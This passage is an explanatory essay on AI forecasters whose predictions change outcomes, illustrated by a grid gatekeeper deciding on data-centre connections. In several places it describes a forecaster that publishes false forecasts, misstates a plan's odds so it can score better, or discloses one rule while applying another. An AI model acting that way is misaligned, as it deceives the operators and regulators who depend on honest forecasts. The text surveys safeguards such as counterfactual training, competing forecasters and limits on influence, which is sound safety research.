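One response is to let the gatekeeper choose the future that best meets its objective, since influence is the reason for having a gatekeeper. Krueger and colleagues point out that a collision warning succeeds by making its own prediction false. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar use of readmission forecasts in hospitals, where a high forecast prompts extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. In the earlier example, a gatekeeper that never compared the futures its policies would create could keep refusing data centres at a cost of £10 million a year, when approving them would cost £2 million.

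But the gatekeeper that refused every site was also optimising, and its score rewarded those refusals. A more capable optimiser would find more of the gaps between the written objective and what people want.

Some of the available influence is also deceptive. With 82 MW of firm load, the consistent forecast was 101 MW, and publishing a false forecast of 102 MW brought the average load down to the 100 MW limit. Once operators notice that the forecasts run 2 MW high, they will subtract 2 MW and act as though the forecast were 100 MW. The load will then be 102 MW, which matches the published forecast but exceeds the line's limit by 2 MW.

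An institution can mislead people about its rule as well as its forecasts. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyses institutions that disclose one model and decide with another, so people adapt to a model that isn't used to judge them. A gatekeeper might publish a strict rule to discourage risky requests while applying a looser one. The verifier could guard against this by checking that the published rule matches the one in use.

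Fybish and Susnjak report Khosrowi's broader criticism that welcoming a model's influence may let values shape the model in ways that damage its credibility. Khosrowi also rejects counteracting the influence, because doing so may give up real benefits. A gatekeeper could reasonably optimise over open measures, such as prices and caps, but not over its forecasts. Operators can plan around a known high price, but a forecast is useful to them only if it is honest.

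### Forecasting without a stake in the outcome

A forecaster gains nothing by steering events if it is asked to predict what would happen without its influence. The simplest version is a *counterfactual* forecast, which predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Engineers could score the forecast only when they had kept it hidden, so no forecast that anyone acted on would earn a reward.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer assumes nobody sees it, so reading it makes that assumption false. For the ten identical sites, the counterfactual answer of 120 MW would be correct only if nobody saw it.

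LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, uses a more elaborate version that does represent the effects. It trains the system on questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give. The answers for every forecast a gatekeeper might publish would together make up the response map.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a training safeguard that bars engineers from rewarding or selecting a predictor for what happens after its deployment. They can add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as facts to explain. For instance, they could retrain a gatekeeper on last year's loads, but could not pick the version that had made the smallest errors in service. This rule forbids the kind of selection that caused the trouble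 in the 2020 experiments.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained this way is unlikely to be dangerous, because causing serious harm through forecasts would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training favours them. They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, times the factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that this product is small but don't measure it. The proof also leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are a more ordinary way for a gatekeeper to overload a line.

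Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering the counterfactual questions accurately is an open problem. A gatekeeper's records cover only the forecasts it published, so engineers would again need random variations or a model of the operators' incentives.

Even a correct response map doesn't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to separate code, which follows written criteria such as preferring a lower predicted chance of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the code can pick one that is nearly consistent. The choice still affects the future, but people can audit the criteria behind it.

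Heitzig prefers to remove the choice by reporting a range set by a fixed rule. The range runs from what would happen without a forecast to the consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach from there, provided that higher forecasts never lower the outcome and that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing the values within it would. In the example of the ten proposed data centres, reserves of 100, 200 and 300 MW were all consistent. If the reserve without a forecast would be 190 MW, the reported range is 100 to 190 MW, and if it would be 210 MW, the range is 210 to 300 MW.

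This rule does not favour any outcome, but people in a region that starts at 190 MW never find out that it could have had 300 MW. Heitzig also offers a wider range, here 100 to 300 MW, that includes every consistent forecast. Neither range determines whether a gatekeeper should approve a particular data centre.

### Letting people choose

People could make that choice themselves if the gatekeeper told them what each option would lead to. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. But conditional forecasts of many cases without distancing and few with it can both be correct whatever policymakers decide.

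For the data centres, a regulator would learn what reserve to expect for each number of approvals. It could then also consider jobs, noise and cost, which the gatekeeper's objective may omit.

The method requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the regulator's decision. If developers also read that the reserve will reach 300 MW and install smaller batteries because so much seems to be available, the forecast will be wrong even though the regulator approved all ten projects.

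The forecaster may also gain by misdescribing an option. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the decision-maker chooses the better plan and the forecaster scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that the better plan has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the worse plan and the forecaster scores −0.56 on average, because that plan's outcome is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the better plan.

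Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average of the others'. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering towards a predictable plan, because its rivals benefit equally. If one forecaster understates how good the better plan is, another can describe it truthfully, get the decision-maker to choose it, and score higher. Hudson proved that the decision-maker chooses the best plan if every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight possible actions, this competition kept forecasts accurate and removed manipulation that models had already learned.

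A human choice takes time, however, and the options must be detailed enough. If the regulator approves "six sites" without naming them, forecasts can still influence which sites are selected. But detailed options can be numerous, since ten requests allow 1,024 combinations of approval and refusal. Hudson gives a method that finds the best option by repeatedly halving the list, which takes ten comparisons here, and another that needs only one comparison. Even so, a person who had to approve a recommendation every half hour would probably stop reading the recommendations.

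People can realistically set the rules and reserve targets, decide on the large connections, and leave the half-hourly decisions to the gatekeeper. They could also compare policies by their expected effects over a year, which they have time to understand. The gatekeeper would still have some influence within those rules, so how much it has also matters.

### Limiting the influence itself

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can steer a population. Write *z*(*u*) for the present data of participant *u*, such as a site's load, and *z_f*(*u*) for what it would be if the firm took action *f*. Performative power is

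*P* = the largest value, over all available actions *f*, of the average expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*).

At the consistent forecast of 95 MW, five of the ten sites run. Publishing 120 MW would stop those five, and publishing 70 MW would start the other five. Either forecast would change the load by 25 MW, so the gatekeeper's power through forecasts is 2.5 MW per site, averaged over all ten.

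A regulator can put a lower bound on this power by measuring the effect of any one action, without knowing the gatekeeper's objective or how the market works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the measure can also quantify the effect of past conduct, which would help a regulator investigating a complaint.

The measure also gives an upper limit on what a gatekeeper can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that simply fits its model to past data does at most 4*L_zP* worse than one that exploits its influence fully, where *P* is the power and *L_z* is how fast the loss changes with the data. If each megawatt changes the loss by at most £20, the difference is at most £200 per site for a power of 2.5 MW and £20 for 0.25 MW. When the influence is small enough, the original dilemma almost disappears, because exploiting the influence gains little over ignoring it.

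The case for capping the share of a system that one gatekeeper controls is that a smaller share gives it less power. If ten gatekeepers each served a random tenth of the sites, each would have a tenth of the power of a single gatekeeper serving them all. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of firms dividing a system this way grows, the outcome approaches a performatively stable one, in which each firm's policy is the best response to the data that firm sees.

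A stable outcome can still be bad. Suppose ten gatekeepers each rule on one of the proposed data centres, and refuse it if they expect a reserve of 150 MW or less. A single approval would raise the reserve only from 100 to 120 MW, so all ten refuse. One gatekeeper for the whole region could approve every project and reach 300 MW. A cap therefore prevents useful coordination as well as harmful steering, and a regulator would have to coordinate the decisions instead.

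A cap also fails if the gatekeepers act together, because they then have the combined power of a monopoly. Ten gatekeepers that run the same company's software might behave alike without any agreement, so a cap should limit the number of sites under each model as well as under each owner.

Competition between gatekeepers would be a poor substitute for a cap. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, two firms that offer the same service can each lower their threshold for accepting people until going lower would lose money, which reduces both firms' power to zero. Gatekeepers that competed for sites might likewise approve ever riskier requests, and an overload would harm homes that had no say in the choice. Giving sites alternatives is safer. A data centre with its own battery can tolerate a refusal, so the gatekeeper has less power over it.

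Dividing control creates another problem, because the gatekeepers respond to one another. Two of them might share an upstream line with 10 MW to spare. If each admits two 5 MW sites, the line goes 10 MW over its limit. Each then detects the overload and stops its two sites, leaving 10 MW spare again. Each decision would be correct if the other gatekeeper did nothing. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety argument holds when several predictors interact.

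Giving each gatekeeper a fixed 5 MW would stop the oscillation, since neither would need to predict the other. Each could admit one site, and the line would stay within its limit. But if one area had no requests that hour, its 5 MW would go unused while a site in the other area waited. The gatekeepers could lend each other unused capacity, as long as the lender gave up its claim before the borrower admitted another site.
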